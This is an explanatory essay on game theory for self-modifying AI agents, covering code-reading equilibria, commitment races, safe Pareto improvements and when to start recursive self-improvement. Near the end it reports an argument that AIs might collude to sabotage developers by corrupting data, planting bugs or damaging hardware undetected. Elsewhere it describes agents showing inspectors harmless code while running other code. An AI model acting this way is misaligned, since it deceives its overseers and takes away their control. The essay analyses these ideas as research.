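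Simulation has a practical advantage over proof when the opponent is a large neural network. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be impossible to prove anything about such a network's output, but another program can still run the network.

The method is harder with three players because each program must simulate two others, so each run starts nearly two new runs on average and the total can grow without end. A program also can't just simulate one opponent picked at random. Cooper and colleagues give a game in which players 2 and 3 can each cooperate or defect, while player 1 can cooperate or punish one of them. Everyone gets 6 if all three cooperate. If player 2 alone defects, it gets 11. To deter this, player 1 must punish player 2 and player 3 must defect in response, which leaves player 2 with 5. But if player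 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 is cheating or responding to cheating by player 3.

One solution is to give every program the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place. Each program simulates all the players in those earlier rounds, identifies who defected first and responds. The depth of the simulations can't exceed the number of rounds, so the process ends. Without the shared sequence, simulation still supports cooperation in this game, but in some other games it can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

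### Readable code permits bad outcomes too

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result describing every payoff that players can get in equilibrium. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. Players can get a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if independently chosen strategies can produce those payoffs and each player gets at least its minimax payoff.

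In the prisoner's dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Lopsided deals are equilibria too. Suppose A's program defects 40% of the time and B's always cooperates, but each switches to permanent defection if the other's code doesn't exactly match a specified program. A then gets 2.4 on average and B gets 1.2. B would get at most 1 by submitting any other program, so it does better to accept the deal.

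The range of outcomes is wider for the two producers in the output game, who earned 100 each with their original goals and 72 each after both changed their goals. Suppose they can read each other's programs. If both run a program that makes 7.5 units, but makes 30 if the other's code is different, they earn 112.5 each. If the program makes 15 units instead of 7.5, they earn nothing. Both pairs of programs are equilibria, because a producer that switches to a different program causes the other to make 30 units, and then it can't make a profit at any output. Readable code can therefore leave the producers better off than they were with their original goals, or worse off than they were after changing them.

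Something else has to determine which equilibrium they reach. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with a library of eight programs, including a bounded FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 0. They found 21 basic equilibria, which fall into three groups. Players always cooperate in the first group and always defect in the second. The third group is a single equilibrium in which both cooperate 11/18 of the time and each gets 1.5 on average. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose the bounded FairBot at least 1/9 of the time.

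They then simulated evolution from random starting populations, with programs that earned more becoming more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. When they added two more programs, 97.5% did. This is encouraging, but an evolving population can try many programs and drop those that do badly. Agents that each rewrite themselves once, without knowing what the others will choose, may pick programs that demand different deals. (If each insists on 2.4 for itself, both get 1.)

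### What the agents must be able to see

Critch and colleagues assume that each program receives an accurate copy of the other's code. A real agent might show harmless code and run something else, or reveal only part of its code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), agents see only a number that measures how similar they are, which can still be enough for them to cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues tested how much an agent needs to know about its opponent to cooperate. Each program in their experiment received a signal that narrowed down which of eight programs it was facing. It cooperated if, given the signal, the opponent was likely enough to be a program it would cooperate with. They measured transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty that the signal removed. When programs required a probability of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47.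 At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% needed a transparency of 0.14 or 0.07, depending on whether the signal reflected the opponent's behaviour or its code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The thresholds depend on the set of programs, but the sudden change suggests that a small loss of transparency can end cooperation altogether.

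An agent must also understand the code it sees. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Replacing all the names in the code with meaningless strings lowered its accuracy only to 84.2%. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. Current models are probably more accurate, but predicting how a program treats an unconditional cooperator is easier than predicting how it treats another program that is trying to predict it.

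Such accuracy may be enough if the errors are random. Suppose each agent wants to cooperate only with agents like itself, and reads its opponent correctly with probability a. Two such agents get 1 + a each on average. A defector facing one of them gets 3 − 2a, so an agent does worse by becoming a defector if a is above 2/3. At 85% accuracy, the conditional cooperator gets 1.85 and the defector 1.3. But an opponent that wants to exploit the reader will write code that is easy to misread, so the reader's accuracy against it may be well below average. FairBot avoids this problem because it defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so tangled code doesn't win its cooperation. For the same reason, FairBot will also defect against well-meaning agents whose code it can't analyse, which could include most neural networks.

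Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had two copies of the language model Kimi K2 play each other by writing Python programs. In each of ten stages, each copy wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. The programs could read each other's code, and before each new stage the models saw the code their opponent had used in the previous one. The researchers told some models to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game about collecting coins on a grid.

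All three types generally did best against the cooperative type, but they exploited it only moderately. The deceptive type did not do much better than its opponents. The researchers then used the average payoffs to calculate how a mixed population would evolve. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

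These results are weak evidence that agents can cooperate by reading each other's code. Each program played ten rounds, so it could reward and punish its opponent without reading any code. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple strategies that respond to the opponent's earlier moves. Agents couldn't use such strategies in a one-shot game with high stakes.

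### Rewriting after inspection

Suppose two agents read each other's code and each confirms that the other is a FairBot. One of them then replaces itself with DefectBot before it acts. The other has already decided to cooperate, so the agent that changed gets 3 instead of 2. If both agents expect this, neither can rely on what it has read, so both defect and get 1.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem that covers this situation if we treat a late rewrite as a change the opponent can't see. Suppose that, whatever program a player submits, it could substitute another that looks the same to its opponent but takes any action the player likes. If both players can do this, the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are those of the underlying game. In the prisoner's dilemma that means mutual defection. (They mention black-box testing as an example: a program can behave well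 on every test input and differently elsewhere.)

The protection against late changes doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a late rewrite succeeds with probability s, and otherwise the opponent notices and defects. Attempting one then yields an average of 3s + (1 − s) = 1 + 2s, which is less than the 2 from honest cooperation if s is below one half. If successful betrayal yielded 11 instead of 3, s would have to be below 10%.

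This protection is hard to provide when agents can keep modifying themselves. An agent that turned itself into a FairBot can change again, and if it still has its original goals, it has a motive to do so once the inspection is over. An agent that has made cooperation one of its goals is safer, since it would normally want to keep that goal. (Its disposition would resemble that of the philosopher David Gauthier's constrained maximisers.) But the other agent has to confirm that the goal is really there, which may be much harder than reading a short program.

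The inspector must also predict what the other agent will become. The FairBot proof works because both programs are fixed. If the other agent can improve itself between inspection and action, the inspector has to show that every successor the agent might build will cooperate, including successors smarter than the inspector. Agents already find this hard to show for their own successors, and it is harder here because the inspector doesn't control the design. The other agent could also leave the inspected program unchanged and build a separate agent that defects.

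One remedy is to freeze each agent's code from when it is read until the agent acts. This could work for a single quick choice, such as the two funds' donations, if a trusted computer ran both programs as soon as they had read each other. It works less well for a promise with no end date, such as keeping at least half of one's weight on one's original goals. An agent frozen for that long gives up the improvements that made self-modification attractive.

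Repeated inspection would let the agents keep rewriting themselves. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma every round and count each round 0.9 times as much as the one before. An agent that starts cheating just after an inspection gets 3 a round until the next one, then 1 a round because its partner stops cooperating for good. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 2 a round. Cheating is worse than cooperating if inspections are at most six rounds apart, and better if they are further apart. Repeated inspection doesn't help if a single betrayal can destroy the other agent, because the victim can't punish the cheater afterwards.

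Conitzer and Oesterheld describe another approach, which they compare to nuclear disarmament. The agents take turns removing some of their own options, and each verifies the other's last step before taking its next one. For AI systems, a step could be adding a line of code that rules out certain strategies. The steps must be arranged so that neither agent gains by stopping at any point, and some games have no such arrangement. If the agents can rewrite themselves, each removal must also be irreversible, since an agent that could restore a deleted option would have reason to do so once the other had finished removing its own.

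## When each agent hurries to commit before the others

Agents that can bind themselves and read each other's code can use these abilities to cooperate or to make demands. If one agent irrevocably binds itself to fight unless it gets most of what it wants, the other must give in or fight. If both bind themselves this way before either learns what the other has done, they will have to fight.

### The game of chicken

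In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes that the other will swerve:

| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A holds firm** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Holding firm is not a dominant strategy in chicken. It gives a driver 1 more than yielding if the other driver yields, but 1 less if the other holds firm. Step 3 of the argument, in which each agent gains by changing itself whatever the others do, therefore fails. Committing is attractive if an agent does it first. If A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees this, B can only choose between yielding for 1 and holding firm for 0, so B yields and A gets 4.

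Now suppose both can commit but neither can see what the other has done. Let p be the probability that B holds firm. A expects p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p from yielding and 4(1 − p) from holding firm, and these are equal when p is one half. So in one equilibrium, each driver holds firm half the time. They collide one time in four, and each expects a payoff of 2, compared with 3 if both yielded.

Drivers who can't commit, but must each choose once, at the same moment, face the same table and can end up with the same payoff of 2. So the power to commit causes a loss only if the drivers would have done better without it. For example, they might have dealt with each other often enough to benefit from restraint, or seen the collision coming and backed down in time, which a driver with no steering wheel can't do.

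### Why committing early means knowing less

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes agents that race to bind themselves before others do. He is concerned with agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. (He calls them "consequentialists", but he doesn't mean people who hold the moral view that Parfit discussed.)

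He calls such an agent both a coward and a bully. It is a coward because, once it learns that the other driver has committed, it compares 1 with 0 and yields, even though the other driver created the danger on purpose. It is a bully because it will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. Concern for reputation often restrains both, since giving in once may invite more threats later. But when the stakes are high or reputation matters little, the agent that commits first can largely control what the other does.

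"First" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, which can differ from the order of events. Suppose A commits on Monday and B commits on Friday without knowing this. A's earlier date gives it no advantage, and the two collide. Now suppose A instead studies B's code on Monday and correctly predicts that B will commit on Friday. A yields to a commitment B hasn't made yet, and so loses because it predicted B correctly.

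An agent may therefore gain by committing before it looks at the others, or even before it has thought much about what they might do. Kokotajlo argues that agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but that each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest, so they commit while they still know too little to do it well. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't bind herself to do it.

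Even commitments that look defensive can be disastrous. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve to punish bullying severely but define bullying differently. One treats any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, where that solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains from a deal. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

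Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of a resource, and A can use all 100 but B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their claims add up to about 117. Each sees the other as the bully, and they go to war over a difference they could have settled if they had met before committing.

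One objection is that people rarely end up in such fights. Kokotajlo replies that an AGI could bind itself just by altering its code, that its commitments might be more credible than a person's, and that some AGIs might be too powerful for others to punish. He also points out that people do make brutal threats, especially where no government can stop them. He doesn't claim disaster is the default outcome. He introduced the post as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", but in September 2020 he added that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

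### Becoming updateless

When an ordinary agent learns something, it updates its beliefs and picks the action that looks best given the new ones. An updateless agent instead follows the policy that looked best given its earlier beliefs, where a policy specifies what to do in every situation the agent might encounter. It keeps to that policy even after learning that it is in a situation where the policy does badly.

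Suppose an agent thinks that, with probability p, the other driver will predict its policy and commit only if the agent would yield. Otherwise, the other driver has already committed irrevocably. If the agent's policy is to yield to committed drivers, it gets 1 in either case. If its policy is to hold firm against them, the predicting driver doesn't commit, and the agent gets 3, assuming both then show restraint. Against the driver that has already committed, it gets 0. Holding firm therefore yields 3p on average, compared with 1 for yielding, so it is the better policy if p is above one-third.

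An updateless agent that starts with p at one half will hold firm even when it sees that the approaching driver has no steering wheel, because doing so was part of the policy that looked best in advance. An ordinary agent would yield and do better by 1.

Kokotajlo says that going updateless is like making a bunch of commitments all at once. A driver who throws away a steering wheel commits for one encounter, while an agent that becomes updateless settles how it will respond to every threat and offer it might receive, including those it hasn't thought of yet. Others can then no longer exploit it simply by committing first, but it takes a risk because its policy depends on what it believed when it became updateless. If it started with p at one half but nine out of ten drivers turn out to have committed already, it gets 0.3 on average by holding firm, when it would have got 1 by yielding.

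Kokotajlo therefore expects agents to have strong incentives to become updateless as soon as possible, which would mean freezing their beliefs when they know the least. He thinks the pressure is greatest in acausal bargaining, where agents that may never meet reach deals by predicting or simulating each other. Agents can't bluff in this kind of bargaining because others can inspect their thoughts.

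### Would capable agents race?

A first remedy is to make commitments conditional on what the other agent has committed to. Two drivers could each commit to yield if the other has made the same commitment, and to hold firm otherwise. This is a program equilibrium, and it gives each driver a payoff of 3. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes collective action problems, such as the prisoner's dilemma, from bargaining problems, such as chicken. Conditional commitments work well when agents agree on which outcome to aim for, but in a bargaining problem each agent may want to make its cooperation conditional on a different deal.

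Another kind of conditional commitment includes a way out. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, discusses a case in its April 2026 research agenda in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Neither can verify what the other has done until both demands are locked in, and together they add up to 120%. Each AI could have demanded 60% *unless* it found that the other had made an incompatible demand. But an AI that will back down on seeing a high demand gives others a reason to make one, so each may prefer the unconditional commitment.

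In later discussion, Kokotajlo made the related point that an agent must take time to work out which exceptions to allow. While doing so, it may realise that some agents will threaten it whatever it does, and give in after all by adding an exception for them.

An agent can instead choose a policy that leaves others no reason to race. If it yields to a committed driver only 74% of the time, the committed driver gets 0.74 × 4 = 2.96 on average, slightly less than the 3 it could have had from mutual restraint. A driver that knows this beforehand does better not to commit. The policy is also much milder than a promise never to yield, because most encounters with a committed driver still end without a collision.

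The same idea works in bargaining. If $10 is at stake and an agent thinks $5 each is fair, it can accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The other side then gets a little under $5 on average, so it gains nothing by asking for more than $5. Two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness will lose some deals but still reach most of them.

The policy deters only agents that expect others to follow it. Suppose a driver deciding whether to commit thinks that a fraction r of other drivers always yield and the rest yield 74% of the time. Committing is then worth 4r + 2.96(1 − r), which exceeds 3 once r is above about 4%. If the driver thinks half of the others always yield, the rest can deter it only by yielding no more than half the time, and they then average only 0.5 when they meet a driver that committed anyway. An agent that expects to meet many committed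 drivers may decide that it would lose too much by resisting.

Agents also have to decide when to resist. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down the road, because crashing into it won't deter other boulders. A commenter on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* argues that updateless agents would swerve if doing so doesn't affect how many boulders come their way, and would refuse if it brings more of them. But this gives a bully a reason to look like a boulder. It could replace itself with a simple program that no threat can influence, and hide that an intelligent agent chose that program for strategic reasons.

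Another reply is that advanced agents don't need to hurry. According to *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), an agent only has to commit before it reads the other's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too long for the other to simulate. Neither deadline is urgent, so the agent can think carefully about what to demand as long as it avoids looking at the other agent.

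The post also proposes commitments that limit the damage from small disagreements. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. If each ends up with x%, then x = 49 − ½(51 − x), which gives 47. Their claims overlap by two points, and together they lose six. They lose much more when the overlap is larger. If both sides claim c% and follow the same rule, each is left with (200 − 3c)%, so claims of 60% leave each side with 20% and claims of two-thirds leave nothing.

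Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the claim about time pressure. Suppose an agent resolves never to give in to threats, except from an agent that bound itself before realising that this exception existed. The exception seems harmless, since it can't encourage agents to bind themselves if they don't know about it. But if agents generally adopt it, those that bind themselves in ignorance of it win, and agents may again race to commit first. The author still thought that the pie rule could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

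Properly updateless agents might not race to commit. An updateless agent doesn't yield just because it has learned of a commitment, so learning about others need not weaken its position. It may not even have to plan ahead, because when it receives a threat, it can work out what it would have committed to if it had considered the matter in advance, and do that.

Kokotajlo replies that this hypothetical is hard to specify. The agent is supposed to imagine its earlier self with its present intelligence but without some of its present knowledge. If it keeps too much knowledge, such as the fact that threats are common and already in place, it will conclude that it should have planned to give in. If it removes too much, it may hold itself to a policy that it now has good reason to think is foolish. Two updateless agents can also start with different beliefs, each expecting the other to back down,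 and end up in conflict.

In these later discussions Kokotajlo was fairly optimistic. He expected agents that deserve to be called rational to handle commitments better than people do, and he noted that people manage well enough for society to function. Most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, for example, but kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. He also thought that few agents would start out as pure consequentialists, since evolution or training would probably give them some resistance to exploitation. He still worried that people might build an AI that reasons in the simple way, or that an AI might pick up this reasoning while still immature and lock itself in.

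### Making the collision less costly

If agents can't be sure of avoiding incompatible commitments, they can try to reduce the damage. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call such an improvement "safe" if the parties can be certain of it without predicting how they would otherwise have played.

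In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. By default, each representative can send an army. If both do, the countries fight a war worth −3 to each. The countries instead instruct their representatives either to send only an unarmed leader or to give up the claim, and to treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as being as bad as war, although it is really worth 1 to each country. The representatives then have the same incentives as before, so they should make demands just as often, but no war follows when both demand the desert. Each country's instruction must apply only if the other country gives the same one, because otherwise one of them could send an army against an unarmed rival.

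The two drivers can do the same. Suppose they find a way to replace the collision with an outcome worth 0.8 to each of them, and build successors that still treat it as worth 0:

| | Probability | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the change | Payoffs the successors act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 1/4 | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One holds firm | 1/2 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
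| Both hold firm | 1/4 | 0 each | 0.8 each | 0 each |
| Average for each | | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |

The average rises by a quarter of 0.8, from 2 to 2.2. This is still well below the 3 from mutual restraint, because the change doesn't stop anyone from holding firm.

The improvement depends on the successors' false valuation. If they valued the new outcome at its true 0.8, holding firm would be less risky, and its equilibrium probability would rise from 1/2 to 5/6. Each driver's average would fall to about 1.33, so making collisions milder would then leave both drivers worse off than if they had done nothing. The improvement disappears once both successors hold firm more than about 59% of the time.

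The expectation that play stays the same assumes that representatives never choose a strictly dominated action and that they play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if one can be turned into the other by renaming the actions and rescaling each player's utilities, which leaves the incentives unchanged. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formalizes the second assumption by requiring that some such renaming match the outcome of one game to the outcome of the other. The assumption is plausible for capable representatives but isn't a theorem, and a representative that cared about the names of the actions would violate it.

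Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that the winner's payoff of 4 in chicken may disappear if everyone knows that a collision would be harmless. In the usual story, the winner earns admiration for having risked death, and without that risk the admiration may disappear too.

The drivers could avoid all this by agreeing on a deal, but two players who each expect the other to swerve would both reject a coin toss to decide who swerves, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. In this example, the coin toss is worth 2.5 to each driver, while a driver who expects the other to swerve counts on getting 4. Such a driver would also reject mutual restraint. It has no such reason to reject making a collision milder, since that makes no difference if the other driver swerves and helps if neither does.

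Sauerberg and Oesterheld study a version in which the players keep their real goals. The players first commit to actions and payments that depend on which meaningless tokens they choose, and then choose the tokens. Judged by the players' real payoffs, the resulting game must have the same incentives as the original and be at least as good for everyone in every outcome. For two players who can also commit to destroying some of their own payoff, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this is impossible if the original game has two or more different pairs of payoffs that can't be improved for one player without harming the other. (The original game excludes actions that the players would never choose.) The drivers' game has three such pairs (3 and 3, 4 and 1, and 1 and 4), so this method can't help them. They need successors that really do disvalue the harmless outcome.

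Payments between the players can help in other games. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, two drivers get −9 each if they collide and 3 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. One driver also has an extra action that it would never otherwise choose, but that would bring the pair a total of 8 instead of 6. By using this action and sharing the proceeds, they can replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. Each driver then gets −2 from a collision, and a driver who swerves alone gets 3 instead of 1.

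### Why agents might decline

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two ways for AIs to make safe Pareto improvements, one of which is to use a surrogate goal. An agent builds a successor that keeps the original goal but cares slightly more about something the agent doesn't value. Threateners then have reason to target the surrogate, and carrying out such a threat doesn't harm the original goal. As in strategic delegation, the successor pursues something its maker doesn't want for its own sake, but here the purpose is to limit damage.

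The other approach is renegotiation, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) develops. Each agent's program makes the same demand it would have made without renegotiation. If the demands conflict, the programs look for an outcome that is better for both agents than fighting. For example, two AIs might simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one.

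Both sides gain from such an arrangement if their demands stay the same, but the Center on Long-Term Risk gives three reasons why an agent might still refuse. The other side might demand more because it knows a conflict would now be less harmful. It might stay out of the arrangement and bargain harder against those who join. Or the two sides might insist on different improvements, which would give them something new to fight over.

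An agent can deal with the first worry by taking part only if its counterpart makes the same demands it would have made if the agent had refused. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this condition participation independence. It may not be enough, because an AI might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but have chosen 60% instead of 50% because it expected most counterparts to take part. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires the AI to demand only what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its counterpart would refuse. Researchers have not settled which condition agents should insist on. Both require an agent to verify what the other would have done in a situation that never arose, which is harder than checking what it did.

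Disagreement over which improvement to use may be easier to handle. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player could accept whichever one the other proposes, as long as it can't be safely improved further. In many bargaining problems, every such improvement removes the worst conflict, so even a player that lets the other choose does better than it would without an agreement.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability, because a hasty commitment could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals may also work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, an agent with no stake in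 the surrogate goal could set its demands too high and leave its successor to face the threats.

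## Whether to start recursive self-improvement when others may start it too

An agent that rewrites itself once can compare its life before and after the change. But in recursive self-improvement, each successor chooses the next, so whoever starts the process may not get another decision. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models the decision to start as a game between two players, such as companies or states.

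### Three levels of risk

Each player either starts the process or refrains. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the player that does it and an expected damage of r to both players. Neither player benefits from the other's process, though Conitzer allows that the true figure might be positive or negative. Suppose first that the risks add up, so that two processes do 2r of damage to each player:

| | B starts | B refrains |
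|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| **A refrains** | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, starting changes A's payoff by 1 − r. Conitzer works through three values of r:

| r | Both start | Only A starts | Neither starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 each | 3/4 for A, −1/4 for B | 0 each | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | −1/2 each | 1/4 for A, −3/4 for B | 0 each | Prisoner's dilemma |
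| 3/2 | −2 each | −1/2 for A, −3/2 for B | 0 each | Neither starts |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, both players do better if both start than if neither does. Above 1, starting harms even the player that starts, and refraining is the dominant strategy.

The payoffs would be different if the players were the self-improving agents. Each would judge the outcome by its original goals and face a risk that its rival doesn't share, that its own successors abandon those goals. Salib thinks this risk would make an AI hold back. Suppose it takes 0.4 off the expected payoff of an agent that starts, on top of the shared damage. When r is 3/4, starting then changes the agent's payoff by 1 − 0.75 − 0.4 = −0.15, so it refrains whatever its rival does and the dilemma disappears. A company may not care whether its AI's successors keep the AI's goals, as long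 as they serve the company. If the successors escape its control, much of the damage falls on everyone else.

### The stag hunt and the flammable house

Conitzer then considers the opposite extreme, in which a second process adds no risk. Perhaps recursive self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. Each player then suffers an expected damage of r whether one process is running or two. With r at 3/2, the payoffs are:

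| | B starts | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **A refrains** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

If B refrains, A does better to refrain too. But if B starts, A does better to start, because the danger is already there and A can at least get the benefit. Conitzer thinks this is close to an argument people sometimes give for going ahead with recursive self-improvement.

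Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and to hunt hares otherwise. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares, and both hunters prefer the first. In Conitzer's game, refraining corresponds to hunting the stag.

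He finds the comparison odd in one respect, since one would expect refraining to be the default, and he offers another story. Two people who like candles each rent half of a house that may contain extremely flammable materials. If it does, a single candle in either half will burn down the house and everything in it, though the tenants will escape. Either tenant would go without candles if living there alone. But if the neighbour lights candles anyway, going without saves nothing, so both lighting candles is an equilibrium.

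Conitzer's best explanation for how the tenants could end up there is habit. They used to burn tiny candles, which were safe. The shops now sell only large ones, but each tenant still expects the other to light candles. AI developers may similarly expect everyone to press ahead with recursive self-improvement because everyone pressed ahead with less ambitious systems. He thinks it should be possible to coordinate on the safer choice.

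### When the second process adds some of the risk

Conitzer says the right model is probably somewhere between his two extremes, but he doesn't work it out. The following extension is not his. Suppose the second process adds a share s of the first one's damage, so that two processes do (1 + s)r to each player. Three comparisons then determine the game:

- If the other player refrains, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − r, which is a gain when r is below 1.
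- If the other player starts, starting as well changes it by 1 − sr, which is a gain when r is below 1/s.
- If both start, each gets 1 − (1 + s)r, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint when r is above 1/(1 + s).

| Range of r | Range when s = 1/2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/(1 + s) | Below 2/3 | Both start, and both gain |
| 1/(1 + s) to 1 | 2/3 to 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 to 1/s | 1 to 2 | Stag hunt |
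| Above 1/s | Above 2 | No reason to start |

When s is 1/2 and r is 3/4, each player gets −1/8 if both start, but would get 1/4 by starting alone. If r rises to 3/2, a player that starts alone gets −1/2. But if its rival has started, it gets −5/4 by joining in and −3/2 by staying out, so it does better to join. If r rises to 5/2, joining in gives −11/4 and staying out gives −5/2, so the player stays out even if its rival has started.

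The game can't be a stag hunt when s is 1 or a prisoner's dilemma when s is 0, and s depends on whether the two processes would fail for the same reason. Suppose each causes the same disaster with an independent probability of 10%. The second then makes a difference only in the 90% of cases where the first did no harm, so s is 0.9 and the game is a stag hunt only if r is between 1 and about 1.11. But s is close to 0 if a single unknown fact decides both outcomes, such as whether current methods can control a much smarter successor. Developers that train similar systems in similar ways are probably closer to the second case.

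If a rival's success in itself lowers the other player's payoff by k, the prisoner's dilemma begins at a lower risk, (1 − k)/(1 + s), but it still becomes a stag hunt at r = 1. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result with a model in which only the first superintelligence to appear matters. If its makers fail to align it, everyone suffers "doom". The game becomes a stag hunt once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is how bad doom would be. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

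### Assurance and enforcement

In the prisoner's dilemma with r at 3/4 and risks that add up, a player gains 1/4 by starting even if it is certain that the other will refrain, so promises and inspections are not enough by themselves. An agreement has to penalize starting by more than 1/4, and someone has to be able to impose that penalty.

A stag hunt needs no penalty if each player is confident enough that the other will refrain, because each then prefers to refrain too. Suppose a second process adds no risk and A thinks B will refrain with probability q. Starting gives A a benefit of 1 whatever B does, but it adds damage of r only if B would have refrained, so A refrains when qr is greater than 1. If r is 3/2, A must be more than about 67% confident that B will refrain, but if r is 10, anything over 10% is enough.

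In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this reasoning to the United States and China, and call the stag hunt a "trust dilemma". They argue that a race to superintelligence risks war between great powers, loss of control and the end of liberal democracy, so each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. They favour verification over binding commitments, because no realistic penalty could outweigh a state's concern for its survival. When both sides see the race as very dangerous, verification need only give them modest confidence.

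Inspections can also expose military secrets, which has made arms control rare. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence because such a project would need enormous data centres that other states can see. They concede that this could change if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing needed. The concession is serious because recursive self-improvement could itself produce such algorithms.

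The fear of losing doesn't decide which game is being played, but it does affect how confident a player must be that its rival will pause. Suppose, as in the forum post's model, that the chance of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a player should pause when it is more than 44% confident that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be more than 71% confident. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which can undermine that confidence.

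### Could AIs refuse together?

Salib argues that AIs that fear their own successors could agree not to build them. Without an agreement, each might improve itself because it expected the others to. He suggests that human developers may already be in such a stag hunt. AIs might coordinate more easily than people by showing each other their code, or by inferring what an exact copy of themselves will do.

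There may also be very few AIs able to improve themselves. In 2024, Salib estimated that several dozen human-run laboratories could make new breakthroughs in machine learning. The first self-improving AI would be alone, perhaps with a few others close behind.

When one defector is enough to cause the disaster, restraint is much easier to sustain among a few AIs than among many. Suppose r is 3/2 and further processes add no risk. An AI then refrains only if it is more than two-thirds sure that all the others will. If each of the others independently refrains with a probability of 95%, the AI can be 70% sure that seven others will all refrain, but only 66% sure with eight others and 21% sure with 30.

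Salib raises several objections himself. An AI may not be able to understand the relevant parts of another's code. People would probably keep building more capable AIs, and might create a dangerous superintelligence directly. The agreement might also collapse as more AIs became able to improve themselves.

He answers that the AIs might act together to stop people too, by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. The AIs would have an extra motive, since people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. But this would work only if the AIs could already resist their developers without being caught. If the developers found out, they would have reason to shut the AIs down, and an AI that expects to be shut down has less to lose by improving itself.

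### Which game do developers think they are in?

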